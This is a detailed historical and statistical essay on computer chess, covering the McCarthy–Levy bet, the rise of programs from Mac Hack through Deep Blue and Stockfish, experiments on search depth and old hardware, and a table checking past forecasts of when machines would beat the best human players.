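The opponents also changed over the years. Berliner thought much of Hitech's rise to 2359 in 1986 came from opponents who played carelessly and threw away winning positions. Two years later, about a third of players were using their right to refuse to play a computer, and about 80% of the others seemed well prepared. Some had collected and studied every Hitech game they could find. Ratings from before about 1987 therefore probably overstate how well a program would have done against Levy, who had been preparing for such games for years.

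### Ten or eleven years late

According to Berliner's *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match*, Hitech was still the highest-rated computer in the world in September 1988, at 2407. Levy's rating converts to between 2430 and 2510 on the US scale, depending on whose correction is used. Deep Thought's rating rose above that range at the end of November, about ten years and three months after the bet expired. The machine beat Levy in December 1989, about eleven years and three months after the deadline.

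Comparing the American and international scales directly would make the forecast look better than it was. Hitech's American rating of 2359 in July 1986 was one point below Levy's international rating of 2360, so a program would seem to have caught up with him after eight years. Uncertainty about Levy's own rating matters less. The lowest figure published for him in 1978 is 2320, which Hsu's smallest correction raises to 2390 on the American scale. Hitech passed 2390 in July 1988, only four months before Deep Thought's result.

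A team match in Hilversum, the Netherlands, in April 1989 allows a check without converting ratings, because the human players had international ratings. Twelve Dutch masters, with an average rating of 2439, beat twelve programs 8½–3½. The programs included Hitech, Cray Blitz, Belle and Deep Thought's predecessor ChipTest, but not Deep Thought, which its builders were modifying. The programs' 29% score corresponds to a deficit of about 154 points, so they played at about 2285 on average. With only twelve games, that estimate could easily be 100 points too high or too low. It still suggests that in early 1989 most of the leading programs were no stronger than Levy had been, and that Deep Thought was well ahead of the rest.

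The two dates also refer to Levy at different points in his playing career. His rating is from 1978, when the researchers expected him to lose, but by the time he lost in London he had hardly competed against people for eleven years. If he had kept in practice, he might have held out a little longer, though Deep Thought's rating was already about 90 points above his old one.

McCarthy's forecast took slightly more than twice the ten years he had allowed to come true. If a single win in a serious game is enough, it was only a few days late, because Chess 4.7 won such a game in Toronto.

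### The required pace and the actual pace

When McCarthy made the bet, the best program was about 1,020 points below Levy's later level, so programs had to gain about 102 points a year to match that level in ten years. Other choices of figures give similar rates. Starting from Mac Hack's rating of 1529 by the end of 1968 and using the smallest correction to Levy's rating gives 90 points a year, while the lowest starting point and Levy's own correction give 107.

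| Period | Rating at start and end | Years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required, August 1968 to August 1978 | 1440 to 2460 | 10 | 102 |
| Actual, August 1968 to April 1978 | 1440 to 2040 | 9.7 | 62 |
| Actual, April 1978 to November 1988 | 2040 to 2551 | 10.6 | 48 |
| Actual, August 1968 to November 1988 | 1440 to 2551 | 20.3 | 55 |

Programs therefore improved at a little over half the required rate. Berliner calculated a slightly lower average, about 45 points a year, by tracing program ratings from Mac Hack in 1966 to Hitech in 1988. He noted that other analysts had reached the same figure.

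The ratings are good enough to give the average yearly gain over twenty years but not to show whether the pace changed. The table seems to show progress slowing after 1978, but this depends on the doubtful rating of Chess 4.6. With Berliner's figure of 1900 for that program, the gain is 47 points a year before April 1978 and 61 a year afterwards.

A gain of 102 points a year would have given the researchers only an even chance in each game. To score three points out of four against Levy, a program would have needed to be about 200 points stronger than him, which meant gaining about 120 points a year. McCarthy had said he was sure a program would win.

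McCarthy and Papert may have been confident partly because Mac Hack had just improved so quickly. Its rating rose about 250 points in 1967, from 1239 in January to 1493 by the end of the year, mostly because a programmer was correcting the weaknesses of a new program. Another four years at that rate would have taken it past Levy, and even Papert's offer to bet on five years would have looked safe. Nothing in Levy's recollections suggests that McCarthy or Papert made this calculation, but anyone who had watched the program in 1967 had seen how fast it improved.

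Later progress was also uneven. Hitech rose from 2233 to 2301 in the last two months of 1985, then took 30 months to gain the next 104 points. Berliner's group lost about a year of that time to rebuilding the part that recognised patterns on the board. Four months after Hitech reached 2405, Deep Thought, a different machine, set a record 146 points higher. A forecast based on only two or three years of ratings could have been far too high or far too low.

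### The first grandmasters to lose

Two programs beat grandmasters in the autumn of 1988. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* dates both wins to 1989, but reports from the time give 1988.

In September Hitech beat Arnold Denker, a former US champion, 3½–½ in a four-game match in New York. Berliner called it the first time a machine had defeated a grandmaster, but acknowledged that Denker was less active than at his peak. Denker held a higher title than Levy, but his US rating was 2410, so he was probably the weaker player by then.

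Deep Thought's win over Bent Larsen in November was more impressive. Larsen had been one of the world's best players, and his international rating was still 2560. They played in a serious tournament in Long Beach, California, with $130,000 in prizes. Hsu described Larsen as the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a regular tournament. Deep Thought won six games, drew one and lost one, and shared first place with the grandmaster Tony Miles. Its performance rating was 2745 on the US scale.

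The result also won the programmers the $10,000 Fredkin Intermediate Prize, which required a performance above 2500 on the US scale over 25 consecutive games. That is about 2400 to 2430 on the international scale, well below the usual grandmaster level of 2500, although Time described the prize as an award for the first computer to achieve a grandmaster rating. Deep Thought had performed at about 2660 on the US scale, so it would have met that stricter condition too.

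Deep Thought's earlier results that year had been mixed. It tied for eighteenth place at the US Open in August (Berliner 1989, *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*), and hardware and software faults spoiled some of its games. But it also beat Igor Ivanov, an International Master whom many considered as strong as an average grandmaster.

By the summer of 1990, according to Hsu and colleagues, Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 tournament games against International Masters and 50% in ten against grandmasters. The first score implies it was about 310 rating points stronger than the International Masters it met. Such a player could expect about half a point from a four-game match against it, so Levy's 4–0 loss was close to the expected result for someone with his title. Its strength against grandmasters is less certain, because ten games leave a margin of about 100 rating points either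 way.

The best players were still much stronger. In October 1989 Kasparov won both games of an exhibition match in New York against an experimental six-processor version of Deep Thought that searched more than two million positions a second. In February 1990 the former champion Anatoly Karpov also beat Deep Thought, which played well for 50 moves and then blundered in a drawn position.

The gap between humans and programs narrowed over the course of the Harvard Cup, in which teams of grandmasters played teams of programs. The programs scored 16% in 1989, 28% in 1992 and 35% in 1995, but the grandmasters won all six contests. The strongest machines did not always take part. By May 1990, as Thompson noted, computers sold in shops were already playing at master level.

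### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Three members of the Deep Thought team joined IBM, where they worked on its successor, Deep Blue. The new machine had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom chess chips. In its final form it examined over 200 million positions a second, more than 250 times as many as Deep Thought.

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game, the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer at a normal tournament time limit. He had lost a faster game to the program Chess Genius in 1994. Kasparov won three of the remaining games against Deep Blue and drew two, winning the match 4–2.

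An improved Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. In the sixth he made a serious mistake in the opening and lost quickly. He blamed tiredness and his unhappiness with how IBM's team had behaved.

Most of Kasparov's complaints concerned secrecy. The programmers could study hundreds of his games, but IBM had not let him see Deep Blue's recent ones. This mattered because he had studied Deep Thought's games before beating it in 1989. He also suspected that a human player had intervened during the second game, because he thought some of the machine's moves showed real intelligence. IBM's programmers had changed the program between games, as the rules allowed, but the company denied that anyone had interfered during play. IBM refused his request for the computer's logs but later published them on the internet.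 It also turned down his request for a rematch and dismantled the machine.

Deep Blue's win in the 1997 rematch alone does not prove that it was the stronger player. Its score of 3½ out of six implies an advantage of 58 points, but one standard error either side gives a range from 40 points weaker than Kasparov to 167 points stronger. With Kasparov's rating just under 2800, Deep Blue performed at about 2850 in 1997 and about 2675 in 1996. Carlini's estimate of 2700 is nearer the 1996 figure, and a program of that strength would be expected to score just over two points in six games against Kasparov. IBM refused to continue, so further games never settled which player was better.

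### The matches of 2002 to 2006

Later programs settled the question on much cheaper computers, first in fast chess. In 1998 Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, 5–3, but six of the eight games were blitz or rapid. Anand won the two slow games 1½–½.

| Date | Human side | Program | Score, humans first |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
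| January 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| October 2004 | Three grandmasters | Hydra, Fritz and Deep Junior | 3½–8½ |
| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
| November 2005 | Three former FIDE champions | Hydra, Junior and Fritz | 4–8 |
| November–December 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, played Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002 under conditions that addressed many of Kasparov's complaints. He had a copy of the program for several months, and the programmers had to leave its code unchanged. If a game went beyond 56 moves, he could adjourn it until the next day and analyse the position with his copy.

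Kramnik won the second and third games with quiet play very like Levy's, then lost the fifth through a bad blunder. In the sixth he had a good position but sacrificed a piece for an attack, and the program found a complete defence. He resigned, although later analysis suggests that he could still have drawn. Levy had also changed to sharp play in the middle of a match, in Toronto and again in London, and had lost both times.

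Kasparov also drew both of his matches in 2003. In the last game against Deep Junior, he offered a draw in a decent position because, he said, he was afraid of blundering. Up to this point, a champion who prepared for his opponent could still hold the best programs to a draw.

From 2004 the programs were clearly ahead. In the last four matches in the table they scored 26 points out of 36, which implies an advantage of about 165 rating points over mostly elite opponents. Adams, then seventh in the world, drew one game and lost the other five against Hydra, a machine with 64 processors and special chess hardware. On 21 November 2005 Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in Bilbao, the last known win by a human against a leading program on level terms under normal tournament conditions.

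Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz in Bonn a year later without winning a game. He chose quiet positions for most of the match and drew four times, but in the second game he overlooked a threat of checkmate on the next move. In the last game he needed a win to tie the match, so he tried the sharper Sicilian Defence, and lost. Deep Fritz ran on a computer with two ordinary Intel processors and searched eight million positions a second, a small fraction of Deep Blue's speed.

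No major match on level terms has followed Kramnik's. He had received €500,000 for playing and would have received the same again for winning, and sponsors had little reason to pay such sums when the result was no longer in doubt. Newborn, who had been organising computer chess events since 1970, thought another match would have no further scientific value. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone and searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second, won nine games and drew one in a tournament in Buenos Aires, a performance rating of 2898.

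Programs thus overtook the best human player sometime between 1997 and 2005, depending on how much weight one gives Deep Blue's win. That was eight to sixteen years after Deep Thought beat Levy.

### Engine ratings in 2026

Chess programs, now usually called engines, are far stronger today, but nobody can state their exact strength on the human rating scale. Testers rate engines by having them play thousands of games against each other, so the testers choose the overall level of each list unless some of the engines also play rated people.

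When programs often played people, testers used the results to correct their rating lists. The Swedish Chess Computer Association lowered all its ratings six times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in total, to match human ratings, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF*. In 2000 it subtracted another 100 points because the top engines' ratings were too high compared with people's. Programs no longer play people regularly, so testers can't make this kind of correction now.

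The lists have since drifted far apart, as the ratings of one version of the engine Stockfish in 2026 show.

| List | Type of chess | Rating of Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| CEGT, February | Normal | 3612 |
| Pohl, November | Normal | 3875 |
| CCRL, September | Chess324 (shuffled starting positions) | 3829 |
| CCRL, September | Fischer random (shuffled starting positions) | 4093 |

The first figure comes from Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*. The two for shuffled starting positions come from Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. Banks strongly advises readers to look at other lists too. Pohl (2026) gives his ratings in "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings for engines no longer exist. The two figures for normal chess are 263 points apart, more than the gap between Levy and Belle in 1983.

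FIDE's *Alireza Firouzja wins Quantbox Chennai Grand Masters 2026* (2026) lists ratings from 2666 to 2766 for the players in a strong tournament in Chennai in July 2026. If the engine rating lists were on the human scale, the highest-rated player, Nodirbek Abdusattorov, could expect to score one point in about 130 games against Stockfish 18 by the CEGT figure, or one in about 590 by Pohl's, but nobody has played enough games to test either number.

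Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is the highest-rated full release on Pohl's list, at 3905, 30 points ahead of its predecessor. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 44 points. These differences depend on the test conditions. Two top engines would draw most of their games from the normal starting position, so Pohl starts them from openings that favour White. In 27,000 test games, White won 9,835, Black won 40, and 63% were draws. More balanced openings would produce more draws and smaller rating differences between the same engines.

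Another way to compare engines with people is to give the person more time. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, would play as well as the world champion with a thousandth of his thinking time. Stockfish has improved since then, gaining 94 points on Pohl's list since version 16, released in 2023.

### Playing grandmasters without a queen

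Grandmasters still play engines at odds, where the engine starts with less material. These games are the most direct current evidence of how engines compare with people, though most of them are fast. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it started without a knight. The developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained versions of it to play at a material disadvantage.

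By January 2025 Leela was beating strong grandmasters at knight odds in blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes a 14-game exhibition in which the grandmaster Awonder Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six. All six losses came in the ten games with three minutes per player and two extra seconds per move, and his win came in the other four. Leela's developers concluded that even strong players needed more time to compete at these odds, and arranged an eight-game match at slow time limits with Joel Benjamin, who had watched Levy's fourth game in Toronto as a boy.

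Leela now also gives larger handicaps. At a 2025 event in Jerusalem, it started some games without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that no human won a rook-odds game with an accuracy score below 97%. Lichess calculated these scores with Stockfish. Some players lost despite scoring 90% to 92%. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something or ran short of time.

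In early 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games against Leela at even greater odds. Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight, a difference of six pawns by Shannon's values. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman slowed the time limit slightly, to three minutes plus one second per move. International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose international blitz rating was above 2700, finished ahead, by 20–14, despite losing more games than he won on his first day. The next best was the International Master Felix Xie, who scored 25–32.

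Kaufman calculated that Leela had performed at about 2582 on the international blitz scale in these slower games. He thought its results would fall noticeably with every extra minute, because humans usually needed more than 70 moves to win. In March he started a new challenge in which Leela plays without either knight, and predicted that winning would probably again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

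## Experiments on what made programs stronger

McCarthy did not mind losing the bet. Levy told the Computer History Museum that McCarthy sent a friendly letter with the cheque, explaining that he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program and was very sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force. Levy is the only source for the letter, but McCarthy held this view before he lost. In his 1971 note, he asked for a program that made explicit plans.

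McCarthy developed the complaint in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), his review of a book by Newborn, which appeared in *Science* in June 1997, a month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He wrote that this level of play required many millions of times as much computing as a human player uses, and he took that as a measure of how little anyone understood about intelligence. The ratio may be even larger, since Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, against Levy's estimate of fifty for a master.

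McCarthy blamed the tournaments. If geneticists had spent the years after 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, he wrote, they would have learned some science but would mainly have had very fast flies. He described three ways people save work at the board. They consider only promising moves. They reject a move that resembles one they have already found bad, unless something about the new position makes it work. They also divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse each part before considering how the parts interact. Early programs had used the first method and one Soviet program the second, but programmers had since dropped both. Nobody knew how to make a program do the third well.

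He also claimed that champion-level play was possible with "enormously less computation" than Deep Blue used. He wanted tournaments to limit computing strictly, perhaps to one second per move on a single model of personal computer. Experiments can test his claim about computation separately from his claim that programs would do better by working more as people do.

### Belle against itself

Brute-force programs played better on faster machines, and Ken Thompson measured the improvement. He and Joe Condon had begun building the chess machine Belle in 1977. By 1980 its special circuits examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, about 44 times as many as Chess 4.7 on its Cyber 176.

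Thompson set copies of Belle to search to different fixed depths and had them play each other. The copies were otherwise identical, so only depth or luck could explain the results. Heinz (2000) gives the main figures in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*.

| Published | Depths | Pairings | Games | Average gain per extra ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 3 to 8 ply | Each depth against the next | 100 | 246 points |
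| 1983 | 4 to 9 ply | Every depth against every other | 300 | 217 points |

Each pair of versions played 20 games. In the first experiment, the three-ply version scored four points against the four-ply version, which implies a gap of about 240 rating points. The four-ply version scored five and a half points against the five-ply version, which implies a gap of about 170.

Searching one ply deeper takes about six times as much work, so these averages equal 84 to 95 points per doubling of speed. Newborn had already proposed a rule of thumb of 100 points. In 2005, Thompson recalled once extrapolating from such figures that a program would be world class at 12 or 13 ply. With perfect move ordering, Deep Blue's 36 billion positions would have been enough to search to a depth between 12 and 13 ply. This closely matches Thompson's estimate, though he was speaking eight years after Deep Blue's win.

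The averages are imprecise. A score of 80% over 20 games has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the gap of 240 rating points could easily have been 155 or 360. Heinz calculated that each match needed at least 1,000 games to show whether the gains shrink as the search gets deeper. None of the seven experiments published before his, including Thompson's two, came close to that number in every match.

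So Heinz ran a larger experiment with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, in which versions searching 5 to 12 ply played 14,650 games. The seventh ply added 169 rating points and the twelfth only 84. The deeper version lost about one game in ten at almost every depth, but its wins fell from 55% to 36% as more games ended in draws. Fritz 6 extended some lines and cut others short, so its stated depth was not a true full-width depth, and the results do not show that Belle's gains would have shrunk in the same way.

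In a variation that bears on McCarthy's complaint, Berliner's group tested Hitech alongside Lotech, the same machine with less chess knowledge. An extra ply was worth 195 points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech, as one would expect if depth partly makes up for missing knowledge. But each match had only 16 games, so the difference may be due to chance.

The main weakness of self-play would remain even with more games, because both copies of Belle had the same evaluation function and therefore misjudged the same positions. The deeper copy searched everything the other did plus one more ply, which is an ideal advantage in tactical positions. A human who kept the position closed, as Levy did, would give it fewer chances to use that extra ply.

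Ratings earned against people did rise more slowly. By the self-play figures, Belle's speed should have made it 460 to 520 points stronger than Chess 4.7, but its US rating in 1983 was only 173 points above Chess 4.7's rating before Toronto. Deep Thought was about 194 times as fast as Chess 4.7 and rated 521 points higher, or 69 points per doubling of speed. Better programming probably accounts for part of that gain.

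### Why brute force won in the 1970s

Even at 69 points per doubling, programmers could reliably make a full-width program stronger by running it on a faster computer, without any new ideas about chess.

Selective search can look much further ahead than full-width search for the same work, but it risks discarding the right move. With good move ordering, a full-width search of five ply has to score about 56,000 end positions. A program that keeps only six moves in each position can search 11 ply for the same work, but every move in the correct line has to survive the selection. If the program's rules keep the right move 95% of the time, it will follow the whole 11-ply line only 57% of the time. Otherwise, it may allow a simple refutation that it never examined.

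A faster computer wouldn't fix this. At six times the speed, the selective program could search 13 ply, but its chance of following the whole correct line would drop to 51%. The programmers would have to improve the rules instead. If the rules kept the right move 99% of the time, the chance at 11 ply would rise to 90%. Nobody in the 1970s knew how to write rules that good, and Slate and Atkin had stopped trusting theirs.

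McCarthy accepted part of this explanation in *AI as Sport*. He agreed that examining every move had made programs better, but added that this was feasible only because a chess position has about 40 legal moves. In Go, which has up to 361, even a computer has to be selective. He followed Newborn in dating the change to about 1969, four years too early for the Northwestern program.

Thompson's experiments did not include a selective program, so they explain why full-width search kept improving but do not compare the two methods. The evidence for that comparison comes from tournaments and is less clear-cut. After switching to full-width search, the Northwestern program won neither of the computer championships it entered in 1974. It became clearly superior later, on faster machines, as one would expect from Belle's results.

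### Stockfish on a 1996 computer

On 1 November 2026 Carlini, a computer security researcher, published a test very close to the one McCarthy had asked for. He bought a used desktop computer with a 200 MHz Pentium Pro processor and 64 MB of memory, which would have cost about four or five thousand dollars in the mid-1990s. He asked whether this computer, running a modern program, could have beaten Kasparov. Language models wrote most of the code, including a tiny operating system that starts from a floppy disk.

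Carlini used two engines. One was Crafty, a competitive program in 1996 whose source code is now available. He measured the original on both old and new hardware, then added methods that programmers have developed since. One of these, late move reduction, searches the moves near the bottom of the program's list less deeply. Another corrects the evaluation using its past errors. He also replaced the evaluation function with NNUE, a small neural network. Programmers first used this kind of network in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It runs quickly on an ordinary processor because one move changes only a small part of its input.

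The second engine was Stockfish, which Notarianni (2026) identifies as version 17 in *Con l'AI un Pentium del 1996 potrebbe battere Kasparov a scacchi*. Carlini first made only the changes Stockfish needed to run on the old machine, then tuned it for the slower processor.

| Program | Processor | 1 second per move | 10 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 |
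| Crafty, 1996 version | Modern Ryzen 7 | 2614 ± 97 | |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 |
| Stockfish, basic conversion | Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 |
| Stockfish, tuned | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 |

With 30 seconds per move, the tuned Stockfish reached 3180 ± 80. Carlini also had a modern engine on the old Pentium Pro play 100 games against the 1996 Crafty on the newer Ryzen. The modern engine won 78, drew 17 and lost 5.

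Carlini attributes 720 points, or 54%, of a total gain of 1,335 to better programming. The figures match two differences in the one-second column. Modern methods raised Crafty's rating on the old processor by about 720 points, and the new processor raised the old Crafty's rating by 615. The gain from programming is about 105 points larger than the gain from hardware, just over the combined margin of error of about 103 on that difference. The Crafty results alone therefore show that the two causes were of similar size, but only barely show that programming was the larger one.

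The split between programming and hardware also depends on which changes first. Carlini puts the best programs on ordinary 1996 computers at roughly 2300 and Stockfish on modern hardware at about 3700. If the program changes first, the rating rises from 2300 to an estimated 3300 on the old machine, and the new machine adds the other 400 points. In that order, programming accounts for about 70% of the gain. Deeper search helps a program less when it already plays well, as Heinz found with Fritz 6, so whichever change comes second tends to look smaller.

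Carlini's figure of 3300 is an estimate for classical chess, where the program has about six minutes per move, counting the time it uses during its opponent's turns. He could not play enough games at that speed on one machine, so he extrapolated from the shorter games. He assumed that each tripling of the time would add 70 points, which gives 3350, and subtracted 50 for diminishing returns. The gain per tripling had already fallen from about 125 points between one and ten seconds to about 70 between ten and thirty. If it kept falling at that pace, the result would be nearer 3250.

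Either figure is far above Kasparov's rating of just under 2800. Notarianni points out that the comparison is hypothetical, because nobody has played the match. Engine ratings do not convert exactly to human ones, but the error would have to be at least 450 points for Kasparov to be the favourite.

McCarthy had suggested one second per move on a standard personal computer. Under those conditions, on a processor that Intel had released before he wrote his review, the tuned Stockfish reached a rating of 2846. This showed that champion-level play was possible with far less computation than Deep Blue used.

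### Other tests with old machines and old programs

Carlini's result agrees with earlier amateur experiments, some of which used no neural network. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with a hand-written evaluation function. It matched the engine against a copy with half as much time, then matched that copy against one with a quarter, and so on down to very short searches. Adding up the rating differences gave a rating for each number of positions examined per move.

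| Positions per move | Estimated rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 273,100 | 3030 |
| 136,500 | 2977 |
| 68,300 | 2802 |
| 34,100 | 2716 |
| 17,100 | 2439 |
| 8,500 | 2238 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The steps are uneven because some rest on few games and the errors add up from one step to the next. Even so, doubling the search clearly helped less at the top of the table, where it added only about 50 points, than at the bottom, where it added 200 or more. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at about 6,200 positions a second, or 1.1 million in three minutes. Deep Blue examined about 32,000 times as many, but the Pentium's speed was still enough for a rating above 3000.

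Old programs gain surprisingly little from new hardware. *The future of computer chess* (syzygy, 2025), a post on a computer chess forum, discusses a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish that did not use a neural network. Both ran on 2020 hardware, and Stockfish won decisively even though Fruit had a thousand times as much time. Fruit's programmer had published its code, which syzygy thought had helped later programmers overtake it.

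### Could a program have beaten Levy in 1978?

These tests show that the ordinary computers of 1996 were fast enough for superhuman chess. But the bet ended in 1978, and none of the tests used a Cyber 176. The Stockfish 8 figures do allow a rough estimate for that machine.

Chess 4.7 examined about 430,000 positions in two minutes. Its successor, Chess 4.8, was slightly slower in the Hamburg game, where a log reproduced by Friedel shows that it took 245 seconds to examine 713,868 positions, about 2,900 a second. According to the table, Stockfish 8 would need only about 13,000 positions per move to match Levy's international rating of 2360, and about 23,000 for a rating 200 points higher, enough to win a match comfortably. At two minutes per move, the larger number is fewer than 200 positions a second, or about 5% of Chess 4.7's speed.

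A similar experiment with the engine Houdini 3, from 2013, gives a less favourable result. Houdini would need to search nearly 90,000 positions per move to be 200 points stronger than Levy, about 20% of Chess 4.7's speed. Stockfish would certainly have run more slowly on the Cyber than Chess 4.7 did, because a modern evaluation function needs more computation per position than a simple one. But a 1989 home computer with a 33 MHz processor could run Stockfish 8 at about 1,000 positions a second, and even a fifth of that speed on the Cyber would have been enough.

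Memory might have been a greater obstacle. Stockfish 8 had a gigabyte for its table of positions in the test, and Carlini had to work hard to fit his version into 64 MB. His tuning also added 350 points at one second per move, so a program designed for fast computers can lose much of its strength on a slow one until someone adapts it. Still, the computer's speed was probably not what saved Levy in Toronto.

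Even so, McCarthy's side might not have found the right program in time, because slow computers make chess ideas hard to test as well as hard to use. A program improved by ten rating points would be expected to score only 51.4% against the old version, and by Heinz's formula it takes about 4,800 games for that result to stand two standard errors above an even score. The games in his experiment lasted about 66 moves by each side. At one second per move, 4,800 such games would take a computer about a week, and at the two-minute pace of Toronto they would take more than two years. Even Thompson, who had his own machine, played only 20 games per match.

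Engines gained much of their later strength from long series of small changes like this. A contributor to *The future of computer chess* notes that Stockfish's developers build it on what is in effect a supercomputer cluster, although most people run it on desktops and phones. Faster hardware made better programs possible, and the contributor doubts that anyone can fully separate the two causes. Carlini's split describes how much hardware and programming each contribute now that both exist, but it doesn't show how much of the programming people would have discovered without the hardware.

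Neural networks are the clearest case of software that depended on modern hardware. Programmers train them on millions of positions that an engine has already searched and scored. At ten seconds each, scoring ten million positions would have taken a Cyber 176 more than three years. Stockfish 8 is far stronger than Levy without a neural network, but its developers also relied on modern machines to test their changes.

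The experiments cannot rule out that a lucky programmer might have found some of the larger improvements by 1978 without much testing. They do show that McCarthy's side probably had a fast enough computer but lacked a strong enough program, and that the most reliable way of finding one needed far more computing than the deciding match itself.

### Whether better programming counts as intelligence

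McCarthy was right about the amount of computation. He may also have been right that the improvement would come from intelligence, depending on whether one considers the new methods intelligent.

Carlini lists three ways to get stronger at chess: analyse more moves, analyse better moves, or analyse moves better. People improve in the second and third ways, and he thinks most recent progress in engines has come from these too. Late move reduction brings back a form of the selectivity that McCarthy wanted, but the program can return to a neglected move if a shallow search makes it look good. This avoids much of the damage that earlier programs did by discarding moves permanently. *AI as Sport* says in a footnote that someone had told McCarthy that even Deep Blue pruned some moves deep in its tree. NNUE also lets a program learn from examples how to judge a position, without a programmer writing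 down what to look for, and its transfer from shogi to chess shows that the idea works in more than one game.

The new programs still do not choose moves as people do. Stockfish 8, running on a 75 MHz Pentium, examined more than a hundred times as many positions each second as Levy thought a master considers for a whole move. The programs have no explicit plans of the kind McCarthy sketched in 1971. They don't divide the board into parts, and most of their search methods work only inside a minimax search. The networks learn from scores that earlier searches produced, so their evaluations come partly from brute-force search done in advance.

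Ensmenger objects more broadly that work on tournament chess drew researchers away from methods with wider uses and produced little fundamental theory. He wrote in 2011, before chess engines adopted neural networks, but his objection still applies to much of the tuning that makes Stockfish strong. Developers can use thousands of test games to show that a change works without understanding why, which is closer to the breeding of racing flies that McCarthy criticized than to the science he hoped for.

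The case for intelligence is stronger if intelligence means getting good results from little computation. By that standard, Carlini's Stockfish is far more intelligent than Deep Blue. McCarthy meant something more specific, since he cared which mechanisms a program used and whether they would work on harder problems. He proposed imagining chess on an 8-by-32 board. He expected people to play it almost as well as normal chess, because they would treat distant parts of the board separately, but he expected programs built like those of 1997 to be unable to search deeply. A modern engine would probably cope better than those programs because it discards far more moves, but it would still have to search the whole board as one position.

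## Dated predictions about chess, checked against events

McCarthy's ten-year forecast was not the first of its kind, and researchers and chess players kept making such forecasts until Kasparov's first match with Deep Blue in 1996. Most were guesses about when a program would beat the world champion. The table uses Deep Blue's match win over Kasparov in May 1997 as the date of that event, and Levy's loss to Deep Thought in December 1989 as the date of his defeat. A forecast of "within ten years" is right if the event happened at any time in those ten years. "Too early" means the forecaster expected the event sooner than it happened.

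| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Date implied | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world champion within 10 years | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| McCarthy | 1968 | A program beats Levy within 10 years | 1978 | 1989 | 11 years too early |
| Papert | About 1969 | The same within 5 years | 1974 | 1989 | 15 years too early |
| Newborn | 1982 | A program is world champion within 5 years | 1987 | 1997 | 10 years too early |
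| Michael Valvo | 1982 | The same in 10 years | 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Dan and Kathe Spracklen | 1982 | The same in 15 years | 1997 | 1997 | None |
| Thompson | 1982 | The same in more than 20 years | After 2002 | 1997 | At least 5 years too late |
| Kasparov | January 1988 | No grandmaster loses to a computer before 2000 | 2000 | September 1988 | 11 years too late |
| Berliner | By March 1989 | Computers outplay the champion within 4 years | 1993 | 1997 | 4 years too early |
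| McCarthy | June 1989 | Programs can beat the champion within 10 years | 1999 | 1997 | Right |
| Hsu | 1989 | A program can beat the champion | 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Hyatt | 1989 | The same | 2000 | 1997 | 3 years too late |
| Jim Adams | February 1990 | A computer is world champion within 4 years | 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Hsu and colleagues | October 1990 | Their next machine beats Kasparov, perhaps as soon as 1992 | 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early |
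| Marsland | 1991 | The champion loses an informal game within 10 years | 2001 | 1994 | Right |
| Hyatt | March 1993 | A program beats the champion | 2010–2020 | 1997 | 13 to 23 years too late |

The 1982 forecasters were all at that year's North American computer championship. Valvo, an International Master, directed it, and the Spracklens had written Sargon, a successful program for home computers. The Spracklens' date was exactly right, but with so many people guessing, somebody was likely to come close. Others there thought it would never happen, and the most common guess was around 2000.

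### A survey of 43 experts

Most of these forecasts are known because people repeated them, and people like to repeat forecasts that went badly wrong. A survey at the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton is better evidence of what experts expected, because everyone in the group answered the same question. Levy and Newborn published the answers in a 1991 book, and a newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), gives the main results. Forty-three computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. The median answer was about 2000 and the mean was 2005.

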